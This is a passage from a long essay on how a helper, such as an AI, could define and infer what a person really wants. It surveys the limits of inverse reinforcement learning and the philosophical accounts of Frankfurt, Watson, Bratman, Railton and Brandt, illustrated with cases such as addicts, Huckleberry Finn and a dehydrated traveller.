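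Schervish and his co-authors prove that a unique utility function can be elicited using hypothetical acts in which an auxiliary experiment determines both the prize and the state of the world. Nadia and Owen could imagine a spinner that makes it rain with a probability of 20%. Nadia would take the wet-day bet and Owen the dry-day one, and these choices would match their volitions. Since no spinner controls the weather, the method depends on people knowing how they would choose in a situation they will never be in.

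A deeper worry about opening heads is that beliefs and values may not be separate parts. In *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?*, Dai noted that CEV replaces people's wrong beliefs but treats their values with much more respect. If the division between the two is arbitrary, CEV's result is arbitrary too. Dai tentatively suggested that evolution might have favored one particular division, because people who start from similar beliefs and differ mainly in their values can share conclusions without sharing all their evidence. If he is right, people like Owen would be rare.

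Commenters on the post argued about a dog that barks and is immediately poked with a hot poker. One thought that the dog now values barking less. Another replied that it dislikes pain as much as before, but has learned that barking leads to pain. A further reply suggested that the dog's brain may simply have weakened the connections that lead to barking. In that case, the change isn't clearly in either a value or a belief. If human choices often work like this, a helper couldn't tell from a complete brain scan what to correct and what to keep.

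### Any behaviour fits any want

Unlike real people, Nadia and Owen always choose what they think is best. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an observer can infer without assuming that people always choose this way. They studied inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches someone act and tries to infer their reward function, which gives a score to each action in each situation.

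Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a reward function *R* paired with a planner *p*. The planner turns the reward function into a policy *π*, which is a rule for what to do in each situation, so *p*(*R*) = *π*. The planner contains all the person's rationality and irrationality, including the effects of false beliefs. To make the observer's task as easy as possible, they assume the observer already knows the entire policy and how the environment works, and only has to split the policy into *p* and *R*.

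They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces the same policy. So when Fred asks for box A, his behaviour is compatible with wanting the diamond, wanting an empty box, or wanting something unrelated to the boxes. Nor can a helper guarantee low regret by acting cautiously, where regret is the difference between the best achievable score and the score the helper achieves. Whatever the helper does, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half of the worst possible.

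The giraffe explanation is silly, and scientists usually get rid of silly explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. They then describe three "degenerate" pairs that fit any policy:

- The planner produces *π* whatever the reward, and the reward is always 0. This person wants nothing.
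- The planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for anything else. This person wants to do exactly what they do.
- The planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for anything else. This person always does what they least want to do.

None of these is a sensible account of a human being, but all are about as simple as an account can be. Any pair that fits has to contain enough information to produce *π*, so it can't be much simpler than *π*. A program that contains *π* needs only a few extra instructions to build any of the three.

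A sensible account of someone's behaviour can also be reversed without changing the behaviour it predicts. Suppose that, on one account, Fred likes diamonds, love and good food, and pursues them competently. We can reverse the reward function, so that he hates all of these, and reverse the planner, so that he competently pursues whatever he hates. The reversals cancel out, so his behaviour stays the same. Reversing both takes only a short instruction, so the two accounts are about equally simple.

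Simplicity depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the right answer has a one-character code. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a "reasonable" language, meaning one that expresses the basic operations briefly. They also only conjecture that the sensible account is more complicated than the degenerate ones. Their reasons are that a sensible account must say exactly how strongly each bias affects each decision, that people disagree about what is irrational, and that nobody has found a simple formula in thousands of years of trying. But even if the conjecture is false, the evil twin is about as simple as the sensible account, so simplicity still can't pick out the right one.

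The evil twin is a more serious problem than Owen. Nadia and Owen have the same volition once the helper knows the weather, but Fred and his twin want different boxes even if the friend knows everything about the boxes.

In practice, people constantly judge what others want and when they are being irrational, and these judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that these beliefs don't come from observation alone. So a helper can work out what someone wants, but only by starting with assumptions of this kind.

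### What different assumptions recover

Economists have worked on the same problem for decades. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of methods from economics and machine learning, describes a person by their rewards, their beliefs about what each action leads to, and how much they discount the future. Behaviour doesn't determine all three. Even with only two situations and two actions, it takes 2 numbers to describe the behaviour and, by the survey's formula, 11 to describe the person.

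Sometimes an observer can safely assume what people want and infer what they believe. Rawat and Rust cite work on professional tennis players, who presumably want to win the game. By assuming this and placing some restrictions on the form of the players' beliefs, researchers could infer how the players believed the direction of a serve affects their chances of winning.

Economists more often assume "rational expectations", meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, and use that assumption to infer rewards. This doesn't help find a volition, because it rules out the mistaken beliefs that the helper is supposed to correct. If we assume Fred has rational expectations, then he knows that the diamond is in box B, so if he asks for box A, we have to conclude that he wants an empty box.

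Even when the observer knows the person's beliefs, the rewards are still not unique. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that behaviour identifies them only up to a "state-dependent potential", and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this limit to much more general sets of situations and actions. Let *r*(*s*, *a*) be the reward for action *a* in situation *s*, *p*(*s*′|*s*, *a*) the believed probability that *s*′ comes next, and β the discount factor. Then for any function *h*, the rewards

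*r*′(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + β Σ *h*(*s*′) *p*(*s*′|*s*, *a*) − *h*(*s*)

lead to the same behaviour as *r*. In effect, the person expects a bonus for reaching each situation and then pays it back on leaving, so it cancels out. But it cancels only for those particular probabilities. As Rawat and Rust note, *r* and *r*′ can lead to different behaviour if other probabilities replace *p*. Replacing *p* with the true probabilities is exactly what the 2003 formula does, so this is Dai's problem again, for people who make many choices in sequence.

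They also report that watching someone in two sufficiently different environments can determine that person's rewards up to a constant, and that some predictions are the same for every reward function that fits the person's behaviour, much as everyone below 71% in the weather example has the same volition. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) takes a similar approach to an agent's beliefs about the world. It identifies the actions the agent might take under any beliefs the observer can't rule out, without trying to settle on one set of beliefs. A helper could likewise act only when all plausible interpretations of a person agree on what to do.

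*Who is More Bayesian* (2025) analyses experiments in which people chose between two options. If a subject always follows the optimal rule, a continuum of beliefs fits their choices. If their choices are noisy, the pattern of errors can reveal their beliefs, at least within the model the researchers assumed, because people make more errors when the options seem close. The researchers add that in practice it can be hard to tell a subject with correct beliefs and a lot of noise from one with incorrect beliefs.

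All these methods assume a model of how people decide, and the model may be wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) says that the method then still produces a well-defined reward function, but it need not be the person's own. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel, warns that if a model leaves out relevant facts, the inferred rewards can include the effects of people's beliefs and constraints. A driver who avoids a bridge because she thinks it is closed would seem to dislike bridges.

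One remedy is to estimate preferences and decision flaws together, as *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) does for AI models. The method starts from assumed probabilities for both, and when two explanations fit the data equally well, the choice between them depends on those assumptions. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether researchers can influence people to express preferences that better fit the assumed model. This might make the preferences easier to learn from, but a helper who wants to know what someone wanted before being influenced has reason to worry.

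### Charity

Philosophers had been discussing the assumptions needed to understand another mind long before this. They call the problem of working out a stranger's beliefs, desires and language from scratch "radical interpretation". Donald Davidson proposed that the interpreter follow a principle of charity and treat the stranger as mostly right and mostly consistent by the interpreter's own standards. In his 1974 paper *Radical Interpretation*, David Lewis applied charity to desires as well. Roughly, he thought we should credit people with the beliefs and desires they ought to have, given their evidence and upbringing.

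Charity rules out the giraffe and the evil twin, because nobody with Fred's life ought to want those things. But we have to be charitable about both his beliefs and his desires. If we are charitable only about his beliefs, we will assume that he knows where the diamond is and likes empty boxes. Lewis avoids this by considering Fred's evidence. Fred hasn't seen inside the boxes, so he can be wrong about them without being unreasonable.

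A charitable helper can misread unusual people. If Owen and Nadia have seen the same weather records, the helper will probably conclude that Owen also expects rain with a probability of 50% and values money equally in all weathers. If Owen is as described, the helper will buy him the wrong bet. Charity also conflicts somewhat with the original appeal of volition, which was that the helper wouldn't need to decide what is worth wanting. A charitable helper has to decide at least roughly what it is sensible to want before they can find out what Fred wants.

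Lewis was confident that the right assumptions would leave only one good interpretation. If someone proved that two interpretations fit all the known constraints perfectly, he would conclude that some constraints were still undiscovered. He may have been right, but this reasoning has the same weakness as blaming the definition whenever an extrapolation fails.

### Armstrong's agenda

Armstrong later proposed his own solution in a 2019 research agenda for combining a person's preferences into a single utility function. Like Yudkowsky, he looks for preferences inside the person's head. His basic unit is the partial preference, a comparison between two imagined situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich rather than poor. Suppose a man wants to date someone because he thinks it would make him happy and respected. Armstrong's system would record that he wants happiness and respect,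 and would steer him away from the relationship if it would bring him neither.

*Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9*, a sympathetic critique, describes the next stage. The system sorts the partial preferences into levels, with preferences about preferences above ordinary ones. It combines them from the top down, updating its procedure after each level, until it has a utility function over entire histories of the world.

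The 2017 theorem doesn't apply to this proposal, because the theorem is about behaviour and the proposal uses mental models. But Armstrong acknowledges that counting these comparisons as the person's preferences is itself a normative assumption, which no fact about the world requires us to make. He also leaves open many choices about how to weigh and combine them, and hopes that any reasonable way will avoid disaster. That may be enough to make a machine safe, but it doesn't give everyone a unique volition, because two reasonable ways of combining the same partial preferences could rank the man's options differently.

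The dating example also works neatly because the man's belief is separate from what he wants. In an online discussion that included Loynd, one commenter raised a much harder case, the man behind *Time Cube*, a website devoted to his theory that each day is really four simultaneous days. The commenter thought that probably not much would be left of the man without his delusions. His values and identity seemed so dependent on the theory that no single way of extrapolating him would be correct. Someone replied that this was a common-sense prediction about the output of a process that nobody yet has the concepts to specify. That is fair, but it is equally a reason to doubt anyone who predicts that the process would give a single answer.

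## The unwilling addict: volition as the desire a person wants to act on

Fred needed only one fact to ask for the right box, but a man addicted to a drug can know exactly what it does to him, hate taking it, and take it anyway. If his volition is what he would choose with true beliefs, then it is to take the drug, because his beliefs are already true. Yet most people would say he really wants to stop.

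The philosopher Harry Frankfurt explained how that could be so in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971; reprinted in Gary Watson's *Free Will*, 1982). Frankfurt was writing about free will and what makes someone a person, but his paper suggests a definition of volition that a helper could use: the desire a person wants to act on.

### Desires about desires

A first-order desire is a desire to do or not do something. People have many of these at once, including some they don't know about. Frankfurt uses "will" for the first-order desire that moves a person to act, which is close to Hobbes's last appetite. A person's will can differ from what they intend. For example, someone can firmly intend to get up early and then stay in bed because the desire to sleep is stronger.

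A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, a certain first-order desire. Frankfurt's example is a doctor who treats drug addicts and thinks he could help them more if he knew what it was like to crave the drug. He therefore wants a real craving, one that inclines him to take the drug, and not just the sensations that go with it. But he doesn't want to take the drug, and he may sensibly arrange things so that he can't. Giving him a dose today might not satisfy any desire he has.

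A second-order volition is a desire for a particular first-order desire to be one's will. The doctor has no such volition for the craving, because he wants to feel it but not act on it. Frankfurt contrasts him with a man who wants his desire to concentrate on his work to be the one that moves him. This man must already want to concentrate, since otherwise he would have no such desire to act on. A helper could serve his volition by keeping visitors away, but it would be a mistake to give the doctor the drug because he "wants to want it".

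### Three addicts

Frankfurt then compares three addicts with the same physical condition, all of whom give in to the craving every time.

The unwilling addict wants to take the drug and also wants to refrain. He wants to act on the second desire, not the first. He struggles against the craving but always fails, and can reasonably say that he takes the drug against his will.

The willing addict is delighted with his addiction. If the craving began to fade, he would try to restore it. Scanlon explains that, on Frankfurt's view, he acts freely but lacks free will, since it is only a coincidence that he acts on the desire he wants to act on. He would have taken the drug even if he had hated being addicted.

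The third addict is what Frankfurt calls a wanton, someone who has no second-order volitions. He may want both to take the drug and to refrain, but he doesn't care which desire he acts on. He is indifferent because he has never considered the matter or isn't able to, not because he finds the two desires equally good.

Suppose all three addicts ask a friend for money to buy the drug. They make the same decision, but the unwilling addict's volition is to refrain, so the friend serves it by refusing. The willing addict's volition is to take the drug, though the friend may have other reasons to refuse. The wanton has no volition on the matter.

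Real addicts don't always give in. Heyman (2017) proposes that addicts who don't want to desire drugs, and manage to stop craving them, pass Frankfurt's test for free will. He reports that dependence on illicit drugs typically ends after about four to six years. That is some reason to think that wishes like the unwilling addict's are sometimes effective, though the figure alone doesn't show whether dependence ended because of such wishes or because of something like a new job or a prison sentence.

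Frankfurt's wantons include all very young children, all non-human animals that have desires, and perhaps some adults. Other adults act wantonly some of the time. A wanton may reason carefully about how to get what he wants, but he never asks whether he wants to be moved by the desires he has.

On this definition, some people never have a volition, and most people lack one on some matters. Read strictly, the definition would leave almost everyone without a volition about breakfast, since few people form a view about which of their breakfast desires they want to act on. Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right*, avoids this result by assuming that people identify with their desires by default. People usually accept a desire without noticing, and some accept it only in weary resignation. An adult who wants toast therefore has a volition to eat toast unless they object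 to that desire.

Babies and dogs still don't have volitions, because they can't reflect on their desires. But someone who feeds a hungry baby is plainly helping it. So either helping doesn't always mean serving a volition, or this definition is too narrow.

### Watson's objection

Suppose the unwilling addict also envies people who take drugs without guilt, and part of him wants to be moved by the craving, as they are. He now has two opposed second-order desires. A third-order desire would not necessarily settle the conflict, because he could have two opposed desires at that level too.

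Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, argued that this shows a fundamental flaw, because a second-order desire is just another desire, and adding it to a conflict only increases "the number of contenders". The addict might not care which of his second-order desires wins, and would then be a wanton one level up. The same could happen at every higher level.

Frankfurt saw this difficulty and accepted that a person could go on forming higher and higher desires until stopped by common sense or "a saving fatigue". But he thought the series could also end without being cut off arbitrarily. When someone identifies decisively with a first-order desire, he wrote, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders. If the man who wants to concentrate on his work does so without reservation, he can say that the question of whether he wants to want this doesn't arise.

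Watson replied that either the decisive commitment is an arbitrary refusal to go any further, or only the commitment matters and the levels of desire are irrelevant. In the second case, people can commit themselves directly to a course of action without thinking about their desires. Piper adds that people can't resolve a matter by deciding that no questions remain, and that lacking the stamina to continue doesn't give authority to the desire they stopped at.

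The objection seems right. It is still plausible that the unwilling addict wants to stop, but the reason can't just be that one of his desires is about another.

### What a person values

Watson's own explanation is that the addict doesn't value taking the drug. Following Plato, he distinguishes desiring something from thinking it good. In his example, a mother has a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath, but she assigns no value at all to doing so, not even a small value that the child's life outweighs.

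A longer-lasting desire can be like this too. Watson compares two men who abstain from sex. One thinks sex is worthwhile but has decided that a celibate life would fulfil him more. The other believes his sexual desires are the work of the devil. Only the first man gives up something he values by abstaining. The second may still suffer from frustration, but that only gives him a reason to get rid of the desire, which a cold shower might do as well as sex.

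For Watson, a person's values are roughly the principles and ends that they would say, when calm and not deceiving themselves, make for a good and defensible life. These values combine with the person's factual beliefs to produce judgements about what to do, and the person acts freely to the extent that those judgements determine their actions. A helper using this definition would ask what the addict thinks is worth doing, not which desire he prefers. Because the answer is about actions, it doesn't start a series of higher desires.

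The "cool moment" matters because desires can temporarily change what people think is good. An addict might sincerely praise the drug whenever he craves it and regret the praise an hour later. Watson admits that this makes it harder to identify a person's values. He also admits that the idea that most people have a coherent plan of life is "something of a fiction".

Watson treats a person's values as their standpoint because people can reject some of their values only on the basis of others, so nobody can step back from all of them at once. This explains why everyone who makes value judgements has some standpoint, but not why that standpoint must always take priority. In a 1987 paper, Watson conceded that someone can wholly embrace doing something fun or thrilling without judging it best. If so, what people stand behind can differ from what they value.

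### Satisfaction, wholeheartedness and policies

Frankfurt kept trying to explain what makes a commitment decisive. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe his later comparison with someone who checks a sum repeatedly, then settles on an answer and decides that no more checking is warranted, even though they may accept that they could later have reason to revise it. The comparison shows that the addict can reasonably stop asking what he wants, but not that he has discovered a desire he already had. A sum has a right answer whether or not anyone stops checking, whereas the addict's commitment is supposed to help make it true that he wants to quit.

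By 1992, Frankfurt was relying on satisfaction. In his sense, a person is satisfied with a desire if nothing in them is inclined to change their attitude to it. This ends the regress because satisfaction is the absence of resistance, so it adds no further desire that would itself need approval. Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, agrees that Frankfurt's revisions end the regress, but argues that identification is too strong to be a criterion of personhood and satisfaction too weak. Depression shows one way satisfaction can be too weak. A depressed person may stop resisting a craving because they are too exhausted to care, and it would be odd to infer that they now identify with it.

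In the 2005 lectures, Frankfurt describes a man who suddenly feels a desire to kill the son he loves. The desire is real, but the man rejects it with his whole heart, so he has no reason to shoot his son, not even a weak one that his love outweighs. On this view, a person who has a desire must decide whether to accept it. If he does, it gets a place among his priorities, perhaps a very low one, but otherwise it gets none, however strong it is. A person is wholehearted when he has no conflict of this kind about what he is doing and why.

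Frankfurt also distinguishes wanting something from caring about it. You might be willing to flick away a crumb but not mind if the desire to do so vanished. If you care about something, you want to go on wanting it and will try to revive the desire if it fades. Caring therefore gives a person's wants continuity over time, so it suits a helper who needs a volition to last.

Michael Bratman, a philosopher known for his work on planning, based his account on intentions. He defines a self-governing policy as a general intention about which desires to treat as reasons when deciding what to do. A hot-tempered man might adopt a policy of giving no weight to his desire for revenge. The desire may be as strong as ever, but the policy represents where he stands. This is because policies organise his thought and action over months and years, and so help make him one continuing agent. The policy's authority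 comes from this role and doesn't depend on its being about other desires.

Policies can also settle questions that a person's values leave open. Someone may think that a life of scholarship and a life in politics are equally worth living, and commit to one. Appealing to policies answers Watson's objection better than saying that a commitment "resounds", because it explains why the commitment counts. It is less useful to a helper whose friend has never adopted a policy on the matter.

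### People who stay divided

Feldman and Hazlett's *In Defense of Ambivalence* describes Sergio, who has been dating David for a few months. They dance, hike and cook together, and like the same silly 1980s television shows. But David groans when Sergio starts analysing the sexual politics of one of the shows. Part of Sergio wants to stay with David and part of him wants to leave. He worries that his attraction to David is superficial and that his doubts are snobbish, so he can't fully side with either desire.

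In 1971, Frankfurt thought that someone with an unresolved conflict among their second-order desires was in danger of having no second-order volition. If the conflict is bad enough, they either can't act or act as a bystander to their own desires. On Feldman and Hazlett's reading of his later work, there is no fact about what an ambivalent person "really" wants. This doesn't apply to a smoker who hates smoking, because they wholeheartedly side with one of their conflicting desires.

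Watson also allows that a person's values can conflict in ways that nothing resolves, and he suspects that someone whose standpoint is badly enough split has no standpoint at all. On Bratman's account, Sergio could gain a volition to stay by adopting a policy of ignoring his irritation for the rest of the year. But he could equally adopt the opposite policy, so until he commits himself, he has no volition for a helper to discover.

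This depends on what "part of him" means, and Feldman and Hazlett list several possibilities. Sergio may love David on some days and not on others, in which case his volition is definite but doesn't last. He may love some things about David and dislike others, and could still have a clear overall preference. He may love David half-heartedly, which is a single, weak attitude. The conflict leaves no answer only if it is indeterminate whether he loves David.

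Feldman and Hazlett use the case to argue that ambivalence can be good for people, against Frankfurt's claim that it is "a disease of the will". They suppose that David is Sergio's only prospect and that Sergio would be miserable alone, so he would be better off ambivalent if becoming wholehearted meant leaving David. The comparison is a little unfair, because a wholehearted Sergio might stay, which might be even better. But they add that Sergio strongly prefers an ambivalent relationship to none, and that preference settles whether a friend should help him move out. So Sergio can have a definite volition about whether to leave David without having one about whether to love him.

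### Huckleberry Finn

Philosophers often use Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* as an example in which, unlike the earlier ones, it is natural to side against what the person endorses. Huck, a boy from Missouri before the abolition of slavery, is travelling down the Mississippi with Jim, who has escaped from his owner. Huck's upbringing has convinced him that helping Jim is theft. He sets off in a canoe to report Jim, but when he meets two armed men hunting for runaways, he finds that he can't do it. He tells them that the man on his raft is white, then blames himself for being weak.

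Jonathan Bennett, in a 1974 paper on Huck's conscience, described this as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality. Huck can give reasons for turning Jim in, but has only his feelings against it. Bennett concluded that people should sometimes use their sympathies to check their principles. Nomy Arpaly, in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), gave Huck more credit. She thought his time with Jim had taught him to see Jim as a person like himself, and that this moved him to act even though he never turned it into a principle. On her view, Huck responds to good reasons but misjudges what he is doing.

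In the canoe, Huck wants to act on his desire to do "right", but he acts on his sympathy for Jim instead. By Frankfurt's 1971 definition, he is in the same position as the unwilling addict, and a friend who served his volition would row over and tell the men about Jim.

Watson's definition probably gives the same result, because Huck thinks there is a justification for returning Jim. If someone asked him in a cool moment, he would repeat what his town had taught him. Watson does say that attitudes people absorb from their culture needn't be values, but his example is someone brought up to think divorce wicked who remains averse to it while seeing no justification for staying married.

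Later in the book, Huck writes to Jim's owner to say where Jim is. He then remembers how kind Jim has been, tears up the letter, and accepts that he will go to hell for it. He still thinks he is doing wrong, but Frankfurt can say that Huck now sides with his friendship, because a second-order volition needn't express a moral judgement. Frankfurt's later view that love isn't voluntary, and creates reasons instead of depending on them, also fits this scene well. Watson would find the scene harder to explain, at least without his 1987 concession.

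So on Frankfurt's definition, Huck's volition reverses between the canoe and the letter, although his feeling for Jim moves him both times. This is a reason to doubt that endorsement is the best guide to what he wants. In 1999, while discussing praise and blame, Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder suggested looking instead at how well a motive fits with the rest of a person's beliefs and desires. Huck's sympathy may fit with his other beliefs and desires better than the rules he recites do.

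But readers may call the sympathy Huck's real desire because they approve of it. Suppose a boy from an abolitionist family wanted to help Jim and couldn't, because he had picked up a disgust for runaways from his neighbours. Most readers would say he really wanted to help. If they are using their view of what is right to decide what each boy really wants, they aren't relying on the boys' wants alone.

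### Endorsements that someone else installed

Watson also raises the problem of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, a novel in which the state conditions people to enjoy the lives it assigns them. These people may have second-order volitions and act on them. Watson adds that this is as much a problem for his own theory as for Frankfurt's, since the state could have conditioned their values too.

Frankfurt accepts the consequence. In the 1971 paper, he considers a willing addict whose addiction was deliberately caused by somebody else, and says that both people may be fully responsible when the addict takes the drug. He compares them to two people who flick separate switches at the same moment, when either switch alone would have turned on the light. In the 2005 lectures, Frankfurt says that a person's present effort to define and manage himself is what counts, "and not the story of how" he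 got there. The right structure of desires could even arise by blind chance.

That may be a reasonable view about responsibility, but it works less well as a guide to helping people. Suppose that Ida finds gambling dull and is glad that she does. A casino secretly alters her brain overnight, and she wakes up with a craving to gamble, delighted to have it and determined to keep it. On Frankfurt's view, her volition is now to gamble. Her friends could object on behalf of Ida as she was yesterday, but the definition gives them no reason to favor her earlier volition over her new one. The definition also shares a weakness with the happiness test for Fred's boxes, since the casino could claim to be serving the volition it created.

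Discounting every endorsement that came from outside would go too far, because nobody chooses their first endorsements. Huck got his from parents, teachers and neighbours. A better test might be whether Ida would keep the craving if she learned where it came from, but the casino could also make her not care where it came from. Her friends can at least appeal to what she wanted the day before, whereas Huxley's citizens have no earlier, unconditioned selves to appeal to.

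### Fred and Steve

The person who hates Steve in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* is again called Fred. Yudkowsky first supposes that Fred has a deeply repressed desire to murder Steve but consciously believes that murder is wrong. This resembles Frankfurt's case of the father and son, and Yudkowsky likewise denies that killing Steve would help Fred. (He would refuse to kill Steve in any case. He is asking only whether it would count as help.)

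In the next version, Fred has decided to kill Steve, explaining that Steve hurts people and that someone needs to stop him. Yudkowsky then imagines looking inside Fred's mind. Fred believes that hatred is never an appropriate reason to kill, and he hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. But the history of his thoughts shows that he wants to kill Steve out of hatred and made up the justification afterwards. If the extrapolation reduces his hatred, Fred rejects the plan and is horrified that he ever had it. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition doesn't include killing Steve.

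Fred's case partly resembles that of Frankfurt's unwilling addict. Fred wants to act from concern for Steve's victims, but he is acting from hatred. Unlike the addict, he doesn't know this. If we ask him which desire he wants to act on, he will name his concern for the victims and carry on with the murder, so the helper first has to correct his mistake about his own motive.

Frankfurt mentions such corrections in a footnote to the 2005 lectures. He says that what is important to people depends on what they care about, and declines to discuss whether this should include what they would care about if they were properly acquainted with it. He thinks his theory could easily be changed to include this.

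Yudkowsky goes further by changing Fred's desires as well as his beliefs, and then asking what the changed Fred would say about the murder. He also supposes that Fred's wish to be free of hatred, which began as part of a myth about celestial beings, would grow stronger over the years even after Fred stopped believing the myth. Because so much has to change before Fred would agree, Yudkowsky classes this as a medium-distance volition. He suspects that if people routinely modified their own minds, we would find this volition as obvious as the one in the example of the box with the diamond.

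Fred's horror after the change can't by itself show what his volition was. If a helper reduced a mother's love for her children, she might well regret the years she had spent on them, but this wouldn't show that her volition had been to neglect them. Fred's case is different because he wants to hate less, while the mother doesn't want to love less. His second-order desire therefore determines which changes the helper may make before asking him again.

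This works well for Fred because he wishes for something good. Before Huck writes his letter, he tries to pray to become a better boy, by which he means one who would give Jim up. If a helper first made Huck more like the person he wished to be, his sympathy for Jim would weaken and he would send the letter. If the helper first taught him more about slavery and where his town's rules came from, he might no longer wish to change. Huck has no opinion about which the helper should do first.

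## The dehydrated traveller: volition as the advice of a fully informed self

Huck's helper has to decide what to teach him and when to stop. A third family of definitions avoids this decision by having the helper imagine a version of the person who knows all the relevant facts and makes no mistakes in reasoning. The helper then works out what that version would want for the real person.

In *Moral Realism*, the philosopher Peter Railton (1986) gives the example of Lonnie, who is travelling in a foreign country and feels miserable. He is homesick, his stomach is upset, and he craves a glass of milk. He is also dehydrated but doesn't know it, because people often can't tell from how they feel that they are dehydrated. Milk is hard to digest, so it would make both his stomach and his dehydration worse. Clear fluids would quickly make him feel better and even help with the homesickness.

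For Railton, a person's good is roughly what he would want himself to seek "if he knew what he were doing". Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie with unlimited powers of thought and imagination, complete knowledge of his own body, mind, history and surroundings, and perfect skill at choosing means to his ends. What is good for Lonnie is what Lonnie-Plus would want himself to want if he were to find himself in Lonnie's place. Lonnie-Plus knows how unpleasant Lonnie would find clear fluids, but he also knows what will happen if Lonnie stays dehydrated, so he would want himself, in Lonnie's place, to want the fluids.

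This is a definition of a person's good, but a helper can use it as a definition of volition and bring Lonnie some water. So far, Lonnie is much like Fred, since he wants to feel better and wrongly believes that milk will help. Correcting his beliefs would be enough. The approaches differ when learning changes what someone wants. The 2003 formula keeps a person's utilities fixed, whereas Lonnie-Plus can acquire new wants as he learns what things are like. Fred thinks he dislikes dogs, but Fred-Plus would know exactly how Fred would feel about the puppy in box A, and would presumably want him to have it.

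Railton also thinks that these interests explain what happens to people. Tad, another traveller in Lonnie's condition, wants clear fluids, drinks them and perks up. Lonnie stays listless, and would do so even if he convinced himself that milk was good for him. People can also learn from such results. Zhuang (2025) explains in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* that Lonnie might happen to drink clear fluids, feel better, and gradually come to want them whenever he is ill. A helper can therefore check some claims about Lonnie-Plus by watching what happens to Lonnie.

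### Why the informed self gives advice

Lonnie-Plus's needs are different from Lonnie's, so we can't simply ask what Lonnie-Plus would choose for himself. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (Muehlhauser and Williamson, 2013) gives the example of someone who wants to go to the cinema. Looking up the film times would be useful to her, but her fully informed self already knows them and wouldn't bother. Railton makes the same point about knowledge in general. Lonnie-Plus has no use for more of it, but he may want Lonnie to have more.

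Michael Smith illustrates the problem with an example from Watson. A squash player has just lost a match and is furious. If he were perfectly rational, he would calmly walk over and shake his opponent's hand, but if he walks over in his current state, he will hit his opponent with the racket. His rational self would therefore advise him to leave the court, even though the rational self would have stayed to shake hands. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) discusses this "advice model" as a way to prevent the informed self's own wants from interfering.

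Railton admits that Lonnie-Plus might be psychologically unable to set aside his own desires when he imagines being Lonnie. He compares this to a measurement problem, since even asking ordinary people to reflect on their preferences can change the preferences they report.

It is safer to ask what the adviser would want to happen to a person than what the adviser would want him to want. Some people with insomnia fall asleep more easily if they try to stay awake, so an insomniac's adviser might want him to want to stay awake. A helper who acted on that want would make him coffee, even though the adviser's aim is for him to sleep. Asking what the adviser would want to happen to him still takes his wants into account, but isn't limited to them.

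### From Sidgwick to Smith

Connie Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, named these views "Ideal Advisor" theories. She explains that they are supposed to replace people's limited perspectives with an overview of the lives they could lead. One life would then rank best, or several would tie.

The idea goes back at least to Henry Sidgwick. In 1874, he considered defining a man's future good on the whole as what the man would now desire if he accurately foresaw and fully imagined the consequences of every action open to him. In 1971, John Rawls applied a similar test to whole plans of life. His planner reflects carefully on all the relevant facts, including what it would be like to carry out each plan.

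Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), instead tests desires one at a time, by a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy. The person collects the available information relevant to a desire, then brings it to mind repeatedly, as vividly as possible and at the right moments, without anyone praising, blaming or persuading them. Brandt counts the desire as rational if it survives this process and irrational if it fades.

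The chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism* describes a 20-year-old who wants very much to start smoking. She knows that at 60 she will be terrified of dying from lung cancer, but 60 seems too far away to worry about. If repeatedly going over the facts would extinguish her desire to smoke, Brandt would call the desire irrational, and a friend who followed his test would not buy her cigarettes.

Loeb (1995) objects that Brandt's restriction to available information makes a person's good depend implausibly on the science of their day. In 1850, nobody could have told the smoker about the link with lung cancer, so her desire to smoke might have passed Brandt's test. It would be odd to conclude that smoking was good for her then, which is a reason to use all the facts, as Railton does.

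Enough conditioning might also remove almost any desire. Brandt's answer was to count a desire as irrational only if repeatedly representing the facts would *actually* weaken it. Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, replies that this is no distinction, because what "would" happen is imaginary either way. That doesn't seem to follow, since it can be true that a vase would break if somebody dropped it, even if nobody ever does. But "represented the facts as vividly as possible" is a less precise condition than "dropped".

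David Lewis proposed a related theory in 1989, in which to value something is to want to want it. An addict may therefore desire a drug without valuing it. Something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance, that is, after imagining as thoroughly as we can what it would be like. Lewis combines a higher-order desire like Frankfurt's with ideal conditions. On this theory, a smoker would have to imagine being 60 and afraid, and then ask herself whether she wants to want a cigarette.

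Smith's version, from the 1990s, also requires coherence. A fully rational person has all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and has adjusted their desires to fit together as well as possible. Smith claimed that all fully rational people would converge on the same desires about what to do in any circumstances. A person's tastes are part of their circumstances, so a rational adviser could still advise a wine drinker and a beer drinker to go to different bars.

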